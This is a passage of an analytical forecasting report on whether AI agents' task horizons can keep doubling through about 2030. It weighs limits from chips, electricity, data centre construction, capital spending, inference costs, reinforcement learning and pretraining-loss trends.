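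AI companies could also take capacity from other industries. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that if TSMC used all its most advanced lines for AI chips, the limit on AI chip production would rise about tenfold, provided that memory and packaging could keep up. Memory limits this option too, because AI already accounts for most of the demand for DRAM, which manufacturers use to make high-bandwidth memory. Taking all the rest would less than double AI's supply, which equals less than nine months of growth at current rates. The shift has already begun, and analysts expect expensive memory to shrink the personal computer market by 11% and the smartphone market by 13% in 2026.

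The best counter-argument is that task horizons depend mostly on a few leading laboratories, whose compute can grow faster than the world's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates OpenAI's compute at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of a world stock of 15 million. Companies can also concentrate more chips in one place. According to Epoch AI, since August 2024 the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months, while the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has doubled every nine months.

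OpenAI's compute could grow faster than the world's stock of AI chips for a few years if OpenAI took a larger share of that stock. If its compute grew fivefold a year while the world's stock grew 2.5-fold, its share would double every year and reach about 90% after three years. In practice, chip supply would limit its growth much sooner, because Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI want the same chips, and the leading laboratories cannot all increase their shares for long.

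## Electricity and the time it takes to build data centres

New chips add to compute only once they are running in a data centre with enough electricity. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the world's AI data centres had a combined power capacity of about 30 gigawatts in late 2025, roughly the peak demand of New York State. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that power would limit larger training runs before chips did.

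### What a large site needs

AI chips use about 40% of a data centre's power. The rest runs other equipment and cooling. Epoch AI ranks sites by IT power, which covers all the computing hardware but not the cooling. It usually assumes that a site's total peak demand is 1.2 to 1.4 times its IT power.

The largest AI data centre in November 2026 was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates its capacity at 1,037 megawatts (MW), more than the average demand of the city of San Diego. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 is second at 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is third at 824 MW. About one in five of these estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order of the top three could easily be wrong.

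To open such a site, a company has to find land, get permits, put up buildings, install cooling and servers, and secure power from the grid, its own generators, or both. Before connecting a large user, the grid operator studies how the new demand will change power flows and whether the network needs upgrades. The waiting times below come from several Epoch AI analyses and, for transformers and gas engines, from the law firm Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up*.

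| Step | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| US grid connection above 200 MW | Over 55 months |
| Large transformers | 1–3 years |
| Large, efficient gas turbines | 3–4 years |
| Small gas turbines | 18–24 months |
| Gas engines | 1–3 years |
| Off-grid solar farm with some gas backup | About 2 years |
| Data centre construction | 1–2 years |
| Fitting out a building once the roof is on | About 5 months |

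Companies can do many of these things at once, so the slowest step largely determines when a data centre opens. For a site that relies on the grid, that is usually the grid connection. New power plants also have to queue. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* also puts the median plant's wait at 55 months, up from less than 20 in 2005.

Even so, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. They can start operating before they get a grid connection, partly because they generate power on site until then. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, finished its first Colossus site in 122 days. To power its data centres, it rented gas generation and started some turbines before it had permits for them.

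### The case that electricity will break the trend

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, starts from the premise that electricity is the tightest constraint on US computing capacity. Ma, in *AI's bottleneck is power*, also cites Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying his company was short of power rather than chips, which sit idle until a building with electricity is ready for them.

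US electricity demand was nearly flat for two decades, so utilities and equipment makers are out of practice at expanding quickly. Turbine makers often have orders extending to between 2028 and 2030. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that the US AI sector would need at least 50 GW by 2028. The operator of the main Texas grid expects to run short of power in summer that same year, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in*.

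Data centres of all kinds consumed about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, according to International Energy Agency figures used in Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*. Their consumption had grown by 12% a year since 2017. These totals understate the problem because AI's power needs have grown much faster, roughly doubling every year, and are concentrated in a few places. Modelling cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) suggests that data centres could use nearly 60% of Virginia's electricity by 2030.

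Forecasts of this demand deserve some suspicion. Brookings also quotes an estimate that data centres' electricity use could approach 1,050 terawatt-hours by 2026, which would have required growth of 59% a year from the 2024 level.

### The Texas pause and local opposition

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of all data centres waiting to connect to the state's main grid. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) reports that developers must disclose their financing, ownership, power and water use, and how they are protecting neighbours from noise and traffic. The grid operator, ERCOT, stopped approving new connections for data centres of 75 MW or more. It also postponed Batch Zero, its first joint study of how much power each large project could have. In September, Abbott also halted state environmental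 permits for data centres.

National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that Texas's environmental agency was issuing permits again by 16 November, but that there was no sign by 28 November that ERCOT had resumed connections. ERCOT's two audit reports are due on 10 December.

When the pause began, companies had asked ERCOT for 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres. Texas's record demand is 91 GW (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*). The state's chief utility regulator had said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here", and ERCOT has since excluded projects totalling 302 GW from Batch Zero. But the projects it conditionally placed in its top tier total 66 GW, nearly three-quarters of the state's record demand.

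IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* reports that the pause on grid connections in Texas exempts data centres that generate all their own power. It also reports a year-long halt in New York. In Virginia, the Loudoun County board voted in September to pause new data centre applications.

Generating power on site can also provoke opposition. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) describes an analysis that found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, spiked in Memphis neighbourhoods near Colossus after xAI installed its turbines. Drawing power from the grid may instead raise neighbours' bills. Wholesale prices across the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76% higher in early 2026 than a year before, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. Some observers blame the grid operator's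 flawed forecasts.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition are becoming tighter constraints in the United States, although American projects still move faster than those in most other countries.

### Paying more to get power sooner

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) argues that power shortages will delay construction by months, not years, because buyers can afford to pay more for power. In the leading data centres, chips cost about ten times as much as power, so tripling the price of power would raise the combined cost by only 18%. A company that has already bought the chips would lose far more by leaving them idle than by paying the higher price.

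AI companies buy small turbines based on jet engines because they arrive 18 to 24 months sooner than large, efficient ones, though they can cost over 50% more.

Epoch AI assumes that US AI data centres will need 100 GW by 2030, then adds up what could supply it:

- **Gas:** Two of the three largest turbine makers, GE Vernova and Siemens, plan to build more than 200 GW between them by 2030. Grid planners count on about 80% of gas capacity being available at peak demand.
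- **Solar:** Five more years of installation at the 2024 rate would add 200 GW. Because the sun doesn't always shine, this would support only about 40 GW of data centres.
- **Demand response:** Grids have spare capacity except at peak times, such as heatwaves. If data centres cut their annual use by 0.25%, at the right moments, the existing US grid could supply another 76 GW.

The gas figure is for the whole world. US customers provide about 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens's. If their share of turbines matches their share of revenue, roughly 70 GW would go to the United States, of which 55 GW would count towards meeting peak demand. AI data centres could then reach 100 GW by using all of the demand response and about a quarter of the new gas and solar power.

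Demand response is the weakest part of this sum. Epoch AI acknowledges that nobody has tried it at close to this scale, and that technology companies have resisted one grid operator's proposal for it. Without demand response, AI would need slightly more than all the new gas and solar power counted here. Epoch AI also expects some help from batteries, geothermal power and higher turbine production.

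The estimate of demand may also be too low. If the world's AI computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year while energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, the power needed will grow about 1.8-fold a year, from 30 GW at the start of 2026 to roughly 300 GW at the start of 2030. The US share, at 72%, would pass 100 GW in the second half of 2028 and reach about 220 GW at the start of 2030. Epoch AI mentions estimates of around 250 GW but doubts them, partly because data centres on that scale would cost about $7.5 trillion.

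A supply of 100 GW by 2030 would allow a large expansion of AI, but compute could not keep growing at its recent rate until then. If power for AI in the US reached 100 GW in August 2028 and stopped there, companies could add compute only by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. At the recent rate of efficiency improvement, compute would then grow about 1.4-fold a year. If the growth of task horizons slowed in proportion to that of compute, each doubling would take 2.7 times as long.

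For METR's benchmark tasks, this would come too late to matter, because the faster extrapolations reach a work-month in 2027. For the requests of OpenAI's researchers, it would delay the date from spring 2029 to about mid-2030. A complete stop is a pessimistic assumption, since new power plants would keep opening.

### Spreading a training run over several sites

Finding 10 GW in one place is harder than finding it across many. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, said in 2024 that some locations could readily supply 1 GW but that 5 GW would "take some work".

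Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10 GW training run split between 23 sites. Each site would be near an existing gas plant with 300 to 800 MW to spare, and 4,800 km of optical fibre would connect them. Every site would hold a full copy of the model and process part of each batch of data. The sites would then combine their adjustments to the model and update their copies before starting the next batch.

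The main worry is that the sites would spend too long waiting for one another. In Epoch AI's example, a 100-day run has about 1.8 million batches, so each takes just under 5 seconds. Exchanging adjustments takes about 0.22 seconds if the links carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. These exchanges would lengthen the run by at most 5%. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

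Companies still prefer a single campus, because 23 sites mean more points of failure, harder engineering and permits from many authorities. But Microsoft, Google and others are already building connected gigawatt-scale sites, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The example assumes that the whole run is training on existing data, but reinforcement learning is easier to split across sites.

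Spreading a training run across several sites gets around the limit on how much power one place can supply. It does not reduce the total power needed, so it would not help much if the whole country were short of power.

### When each larger site takes longer to build

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that the growth of compute will slow because even a company with plenty of money may have to wait longer for each expansion. A company can rent a few thousand chips within days, but a very large data centre with its own power plant takes two to three years to build. Their best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. Investors are also unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase all at once, because the returns are so uncertain. They will fund a smaller step, see what it earns, and then decide on the next.

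In an invented and deliberately severe example, a 1 GW site takes two years to build, and each doubling in size adds a year. The result depends on when the developer starts each site.

| Build times | When each site starts | 1 GW opens | 2 GW opens | 4 GW opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always two years | One start a year | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
| A year longer each time | One start a year | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 |
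| A year longer each time | When the previous site opens | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 9 |
| A year longer each time | All at once | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |

If the developer starts one site a year, the longer builds halve the rate of growth. It can avoid any slowdown by starting all three sites at once, but it must then commit to 7 GW, or about $210 billion at Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt, before the first gigawatt brings in any revenue.

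Edelman and Ho's estimate is much lower than the figure in this example, since a year for every tenfold increase is 3.6 months for every doubling. They estimate that OpenAI's stock of compute grows about 2.2-fold a year. If the company keeps starting one expansion a year, each 2.2-fold step would take 16 months instead of 12. That would lengthen a four-month doubling time for task horizons to about 5.4 months.

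Edelman and Ho's own projection is more pessimistic, with a trillion-dollar computing cluster arriving in about 2035 instead of about 2030. A delay that long results if each yearly step has to wait for the previous one to finish, so the extra months add up. How much growth slows therefore depends on whether companies wait for results before they build again. Edelman and Ho also think the added time could plausibly be only half their estimate.

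The argument applies to a developer's total compute, and only indirectly to its training runs. Edelman and Ho wrote that the leading developers could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one to two years by giving training a larger share of the total. That period ends between late 2026 and late 2027.

So far, gigawatt sites are being built faster than the argument suggested. One of its examples was Meta's Hyperion, which was expected to take four to five years and be completed in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now projects that Hyperion will have over 1.6 GW of IT power in 2028. Developers in Abilene planned to reach 1.2 GW about two years after construction began in 2024. The site's 824 MW of IT power in November 2026 comes to 1.0 to 1.15 GW with cooling, which is close to that plan.

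The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, but there are signs that the next doubling will take longer. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, about 18 months after New Carlisle was at 1,037 MW. That rate is equivalent to doubling every 16 months. Epoch AI includes only projects already under construction, so a company that starts later and builds quickly could still beat this.

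### Delays to one company and to all of them

Between August 2024 and May 2026, the record for computing power at a single site passed between Google, SpaceXAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If one company's next building is late, another company can take the lead, and the chips meant for the late building can go to another building. Companies also share data centres. For example, Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI owns. A year's delay at one campus could therefore hurt one developer badly but make little difference to the best models available.

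The Texas pause is mostly a delay of this kind. Abilene is in Texas, but the five largest planned sites in Epoch AI's ranking are all elsewhere.

In late 2026, chip makers could not keep up with demand, which suggests that chips limited frontier AI as a whole more than electricity did. If electricity had been the tighter limit, buyers would have cut their chip orders or piled up chips they couldn't plug in. Demand for chips may be slow to reflect a power shortage, though, because companies order chips long before the buildings are ready.

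A general slowdown is more likely to come from shortages of equipment that every developer needs. Three companies make about 85% of the world's gas turbines, so a backlog at those companies delays sites in every state. The backlog also makes local pauses harder to work around, because companies that are refused a grid connection turn to on-site gas and join the same queue for turbines.

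## Investment, running costs and training gains that may not repeat

Growth in compute also depends on funding, so it can slow even if chips and turbines are plentiful. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta pay for much of the world's AI infrastructure. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined capital spending on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies' forecasts for the whole year add up to $720–740 billion.

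### How long spending can keep growing

Until 2026, the four companies could pay for all of this from the cash their businesses generated, with plenty left over. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a Turkish report on their accounts, compares the first nine months of 2026 with the same months of 2025. Capital spending rose 93% to $496.7 billion, while cash from operations rose only 24% to $498 billion. The cash left after capital spending fell from $144 billion to $1.3 billion. Alphabet and Meta bought back over $66 billion of their own shares in those months of 2025, but none in 2026.

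In the third quarter, three of the four, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, had a combined free cash flow (operating cash left after capital spending) of minus $45.2 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. A year earlier it was plus $36.4 billion.

The table below extrapolates capital spending at 84% growth a year and operating cash at 24%. It assumes US GDP of $33 trillion, growing 5% a year. That GDP figure is consistent with the estimate in Clawdbytes (2026), an automated summary of an Epoch AI analysis, that AI capital spending of nearly $1 trillion a year is about 3% of US GDP.

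| Year | Capital spending of the four | Operating cash | Gap | Spending as a share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.73 trillion | $0.66 trillion | $0.07 trillion | 2% |
| 2027 | $1.34 trillion | $0.82 trillion | $0.52 trillion | 4% |
| 2028 | $2.47 trillion | $1.02 trillion | $1.45 trillion | 7% |
| 2029 | $4.55 trillion | $1.27 trillion | $3.28 trillion | 12% |

Investors could probably cover the gap in 2027. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that the four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and that Goldman Sachs expects them to borrow another $400 billion in 2027. The 2028 gap is nearly three times as large as the 2027 gap, and by 2029 the four companies would be investing more than a tenth of US GDP. Spending can therefore keep growing at the present rate through 2027 and perhaps into 2028, but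 not beyond that unless operating cash starts to grow much faster.

Forecasts for 2027 point to slower growth. Bank of America expects the largest cloud companies to spend up to $1,163 billion and fall $163 billion short of covering it. If that refers to the same four companies, their spending would grow by about 60%. 聯合新聞網 reports that Oracle expects its capital spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029. SpaceX, by contrast, plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, up from $88 billion in 2026.

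Computing power per dollar improves by about 32% a year, so spending growth of 84% buys 2.4 times as much computing power each year, and growth of 60% would buy 2.1 times as much. If horizons follow computing power, that drop in spending growth would lengthen a doubling time of four months to just under five. If spending could grow only as fast as operating cash, the doubling time would be about seven months.

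### The reply from revenue

The gap would close if AI brought in enough money, and the laboratories' revenue has grown quickly. In early 2026, Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold since each passed $1 billion. Anthropic's growth had slowed to sevenfold a year since July 2025.

These rates are higher than the growth in the two companies' compute spending, which is fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent findings. If revenue kept growing faster than compute spending, compute would take up a smaller share of each company's revenue every year, and lenders would have little reason to stop lending.

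None of the revenue figures is audited. Annualised revenue is a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year, so if customers leave, it overstates what a company will earn. Anthropic's stock market listing in 2026 adds audited accounts for past years, but these do not cover its current annualised revenue. The Information, cited by Epoch AI, reported that both companies expected slower growth in 2026 than the trend implied.

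Revenue is growing more slowly at the companies that build the data centres. Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39% in the year to the third quarter and Microsoft's 48%, about half the growth rate of capital spending. Investors have noticed, and the large technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after they published their third-quarter results. Alphabet's shares fell 13%.

Even so, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. A laboratory can rent a data centre that another company has paid to build. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. A laboratory that rents needs far less money at the start, but its expansion is then limited by how much the data centre's owner can raise from investors.

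The laboratories' spending on compute cannot keep growing at its current rate for much longer than the builders' spending can. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $40 billion. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI. If Anthropic's spending keeps growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, the two will be spending about $1.1 trillion a year by late 2028. That is more than today's worldwide capital spending on AI, which Epoch AI estimates at close to $1 trillion a year. In its internal forecasts from 2025, which run to 2030, OpenAI already expected its compute growth to slow sharply from about 2028.

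### What agents cost at their longest horizons

METR lets each agent run until more spending stops helping, so its time-horizon chart doesn't show whether anyone could afford to use the agent that way. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord argued in December 2025 that part of the trend comes from heavier spending on inference compute.

Ord calculates an agent's hourly cost by dividing the cost of attempting a task at the model's 50% horizon by the hours the task would take a person. If this hourly cost were the same for tasks of every length, a task twice as long would cost twice as much, as it does with people.

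Ord read the costs off a METR chart of horizon against spending per task. At first, extra spending lengthens an agent's horizon more than proportionally. The hourly cost is lowest at what Ord calls the sweet spot, after which returns diminish. Sweet spots ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 an hour for o3, compared with about $120 an hour for people.

Agents cost much more per hour on tasks near the longest they can handle. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. The cost per attempt rose from about $10 to $240 for a task 2.7 times as long, or roughly tenfold for each doubling of task length. At its full horizon of 1.5 hours, o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times as much as a person, and failed half the time.

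Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord concludes that real-world use of agents will fall further and further behind METR's trend. He calls his evidence moderate, because the chart covers few models and METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from those of o1. If those estimates were several times too high, the most striking figures would shrink accordingly.

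Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that spending per task is rising partly because agents are doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if people did them. A growing bill per task therefore doesn't prove that progress is becoming unaffordable. This doesn't affect Ord's main comparison, because his hourly cost already accounts for task length.

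More spending on longer runs could not have produced the trend alone. On METR's chart, the curves of older models flatten at short horizons and would not reach those of newer models at any budget. Paying for longer runs helped only after models had been trained with reinforcement learning to make use of them.

### Falling prices and the cost of a work-month

All the models in Ord's analysis were among the best available when they came out. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the cost of any given capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year after it first appears. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its price per token was higher, so the cost fell threefold, or about fivefold a year.

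Costs fall because developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones, models reach answers in fewer steps, and chips improve. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) also found in *The Price of Progress* that prices for fixed levels of performance fell very fast, including in software engineering. They add that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models, which also supports Ord's argument.

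A person paid $120 an hour costs about $20,000 for a work-month of 167 hours. The table below compares this with an agent that succeeds half the time, assuming that failures are easy to spot and that each new attempt is equally likely to succeed. The first three hourly costs come from Ord's analysis and the fourth is invented. The last column gives the time until the agent's cost per success falls to $20,000, if prices fall five- to tenfold a year.

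| Agent's hourly cost | One attempt | Cost per success | Wait until it matches a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $13 | $2,200 | $4,300 | None |
| $120 | $20,000 | $40,000 | 4–5 months |
| $350 | $58,000 | $117,000 | 9–13 months |
| $1,200 | $200,000 | $400,000 | 16–22 months |

High running costs would therefore delay the everyday use of month-long agents by months, or by a year or two in the worst of these cases, but would not change when METR could first measure a one-month horizon. Ord's growing lag would appear only if each new generation started out more expensive relative to people than the last. Each further tenfold rise in the ratio of AI cost to human cost would add 12 to 17 months to the delay.

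Prices may also fall more slowly for long tasks than for benchmark questions. Epoch AI acknowledges that small models trained to imitate large ones are more brittle, and that benchmarks tend to overstate their abilities. A brittle model has many chances to go wrong in a month of work. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI expects a compute shortage to raise the price of the best models, particularly for agents that keep a lot of text in memory. However, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes an estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents based on frontier models at once. In that case, agents would be expensive because of high demand, which would also bring in revenue to build more capacity.

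### Reinforcement learning as a one-off gain

Developers first pretrain a model to predict huge amounts of text, then train it further with reinforcement learning. When OpenAI built its first reasoning models, o1 and o3, reinforcement learning was a small part of the cost of training, so OpenAI could scale it up quickly without buying many more chips.

In an invented example, pretraining uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning starts with one.

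| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 101 units | – |
| 10 units | 110 units | 9% |
| 100 units | 200 units | 82% |
| 1,000 units | 1,100 units | 450% |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds very little to total training compute, and the second adds a manageable amount. The third needs 5.5 times the total compute, which takes about a year to reach even if training compute grows fivefold a year. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow no faster than training compute as a whole. If its rapid growth caused the acceleration in task horizons since 2024, the acceleration should end after the first two increases. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* forecast that this would happen in 2026 or 2027.

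If the doubling time returned to seven months in January 2027, the time horizon on METR's tasks, starting from 16 hours in April 2026, would reach a work-month around September 2027 instead of May. The delay would be much longer for requests from OpenAI's own researchers, because more doublings remain. If the growth rate of that horizon fell in the same proportion, it would reach a work-month in early 2031 instead of spring 2029.

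In late 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist used *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, to offer some evidence that AI progress sped up through a one-off change. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models made a similar shift in late 2025. Each company sped up once, which suggests that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning later. However, both kept up the faster rate, and OpenAI's has lasted since 2024, longer than a brief boost would.

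Returns to reinforcement learning are also in dispute. Ord compared two panels of a chart of mathematics exam scores that OpenAI published with o1. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that slope, matching the gain from inference would take roughly 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Epoch AI is sceptical of this comparison because the chart has few data points and OpenAI had removed the numbers from its horizontal axis. In one later, smaller-scale study, a better algorithm more than doubled the slope. Since o1 and o3, developers have also extended reinforcement learning to new fields, so further gains may remain in coding and mathematics.

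### Few scores and scarce tasks

Longer tasks make reinforcement learning harder, and more compute only partly solves this. A model learns from the score at the end of an attempt. An agent that works ten times as fast as a person gets a score on a one-hour task after six minutes, but on a month-long task (about 167 working hours) only after about 17 hours. A failing score also gives little indication of which of the thousands of earlier steps was wrong.

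At first, nearly every attempt at a month-long task would be scored as a failure. If an agent with a 16-hour horizon had the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour of work, it would complete a work-month in only about one attempt in 1,400. Real success rates fall more gradually as tasks get longer, so its chances would be better than that, but still poor. Under the same constant-risk assumption, an agent with an 80-hour horizon would succeed in nearly one attempt in four. Developers therefore have reason to train on tasks of a few days before attempting month-long ones. As the horizon lengthens, the next set of longer tasks becomes more useful for training.

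Partial scores help with training when the work has natural checkpoints. In a software port, tests can score each module, which turns a month of work into dozens of short training tasks. Research projects have fewer checkpoints.

Developers also need enough training tasks. According to Epoch AI, better and more varied tasks are probably a large part of why reinforcement learning has become more efficient. If a person had to complete each month-long task once to check that it works, 10,000 tasks would take about 1.7 million hours of skilled work and cost $200 million at $120 an hour. That is less than half a percent of OpenAI's compute budget for 2026. Finding 830 skilled people for a year and writing automatic scoring for work that needs judgement would both be harder than paying for the work.

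### OpenAI's pretraining-loss data

Reinforcement learning matters less to the trend if pretraining is speeding up, and in November 2026 OpenAI published evidence that it is. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports how well its models since GPT-3.5 predict text before any reinforcement learning. The measure is log-perplexity, also known as pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. Log-perplexity is the average, over all tokens in the test text, of the negative natural logarithm of that probability:

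$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

A lower value means better predictions. GPT-4's value of 0.91 corresponds to a typical (geometric mean) probability of 40% for the correct token. OpenAI's models began to produce major results in mathematics at 0.76, which corresponds to 47%.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

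The slow stretch supports the worry about one-off gains. The blogger thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Over most of that period, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, METR's 50% horizon rose from 4 minutes to 3 hours. On this evidence, better pretraining contributed little to that growth, and the main causes were reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The fast stretch weakens the worry, because better pretraining could take over as the source of growth if gains from reinforcement learning are running out.

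According to thezvi, Ord is concerned that the graph's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Thezvi considers that possible but unlikely, and says OpenAI admits that its test set is small. The set comes from OpenAI's own codebase, so results on it are also weak evidence about other kinds of text.

OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. Without a correction, later models would look worse relative to GPT-4 than they are. This could make the slow stretch look flatter than it was, but it would not explain a fall in 2026 among models that all came after the change.

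Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same data with the same tokenizer and got 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. A similar score from another company's model makes it less likely that OpenAI's models do well only because of their familiarity with OpenAI's code. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December, includes Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time.

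Even a real acceleration in pretraining could be temporary. In the LessWrong comment *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model it released around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply the improved methods to many chips it had not yet used for pretraining, and train several larger models in quick succession. gw's account fits fairly well with OpenAI's own explanation, which attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in smaller part to AI doing research.

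Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute instead of release date. This would help show how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from larger training runs, which a shortage of chips or money could stop. The difference matters for predicting when loss will fall to between 0.68 and 0.70, where OpenAI expects further major capabilities. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the 2026 rate, but nearly three years at the earlier rate.

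## Reasons to expect growth faster than exponential

Some forecasters expect each doubling of the time horizon to take less time than the one before, though shortages of chips, power or money would make doublings take longer. AI systems might shorten the doubling time by speeding up AI research, but other arguments for a shrinking doubling time would hold even if people kept doing all the research.

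### Horizons without a limit

An AI system that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. An exponential curve is finite at every date, so if such a system is possible, horizons must at some point grow faster than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that artificial general intelligence "could technically have an infinite time horizon". They left faster-than-exponential growth out of their forecast, and one of them later explained that any figure for the speed-up would have been too speculative for an academic paper.

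A commenter on METR's announcement of the paper argued that if an AI system almost always succeeds at tasks that take a professional 10 years, it would be odd for it to need four more doublings, and perhaps two more years, to manage 160-year tasks.

Using a fixed success rate is the weak point, because people also fail more often as tasks get longer. An AI can therefore outperform them without succeeding half the time at every length. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, extends the curve for METR's contractors and estimates that they would complete only about 3% of one-month tasks. The problem is worse for very long tasks, because METR bases a task's length only on successful attempts. Proving Fermat's Last Theorem would count as a seven-year task because Andrew Wiles took about seven years, even though many skilled mathematicians had tried and failed. A system that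 completed half of all such tasks would be far better than people but would still have a finite horizon.

The forum post therefore measures something else, the longest task on which an AI system is at least as reliable as METR's contractors. If the log-odds of success are *a* − *b* log *t* for both, with different values of *a* and *b*, the two curves cross at

$$\log t^* = \frac{a_{\text{AI}} - a_{\text{human}}}{b_{\text{AI}} - b_{\text{human}}}$$

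AI systems do better than humans on short tasks, but their success rate falls faster as tasks get longer. The human-relative horizon is the task length at which the two success rates are equal, and it moves towards infinity as the two rates of decline get closer. For GPT-5 it was 4.5 hours, about twice the model's 50% horizon. The human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, and a hyperbola fitted its growth far better than an exponential. For METR's 50% horizon, the exponential fitted slightly better. According to the post, these comparisons depend heavily on which early models the fit includes.

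METR's contractors are also a low baseline, because their fitted success rate on 16-hour tasks is 22% and METR considers them poorly motivated on long tasks. The hyperbola projected that AI systems would overtake them on tasks of every length in September 2026. If people would actually succeed at 80% of 16-hour tasks, the projected date moves to April 2027. Neither date is a forecast of when AI systems will reach a 50% horizon of one work-month.

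Even if the infinite-horizon argument is right, it gives no date for the speed-up, which could come long after the first work-month.

### Skills that only long tasks need

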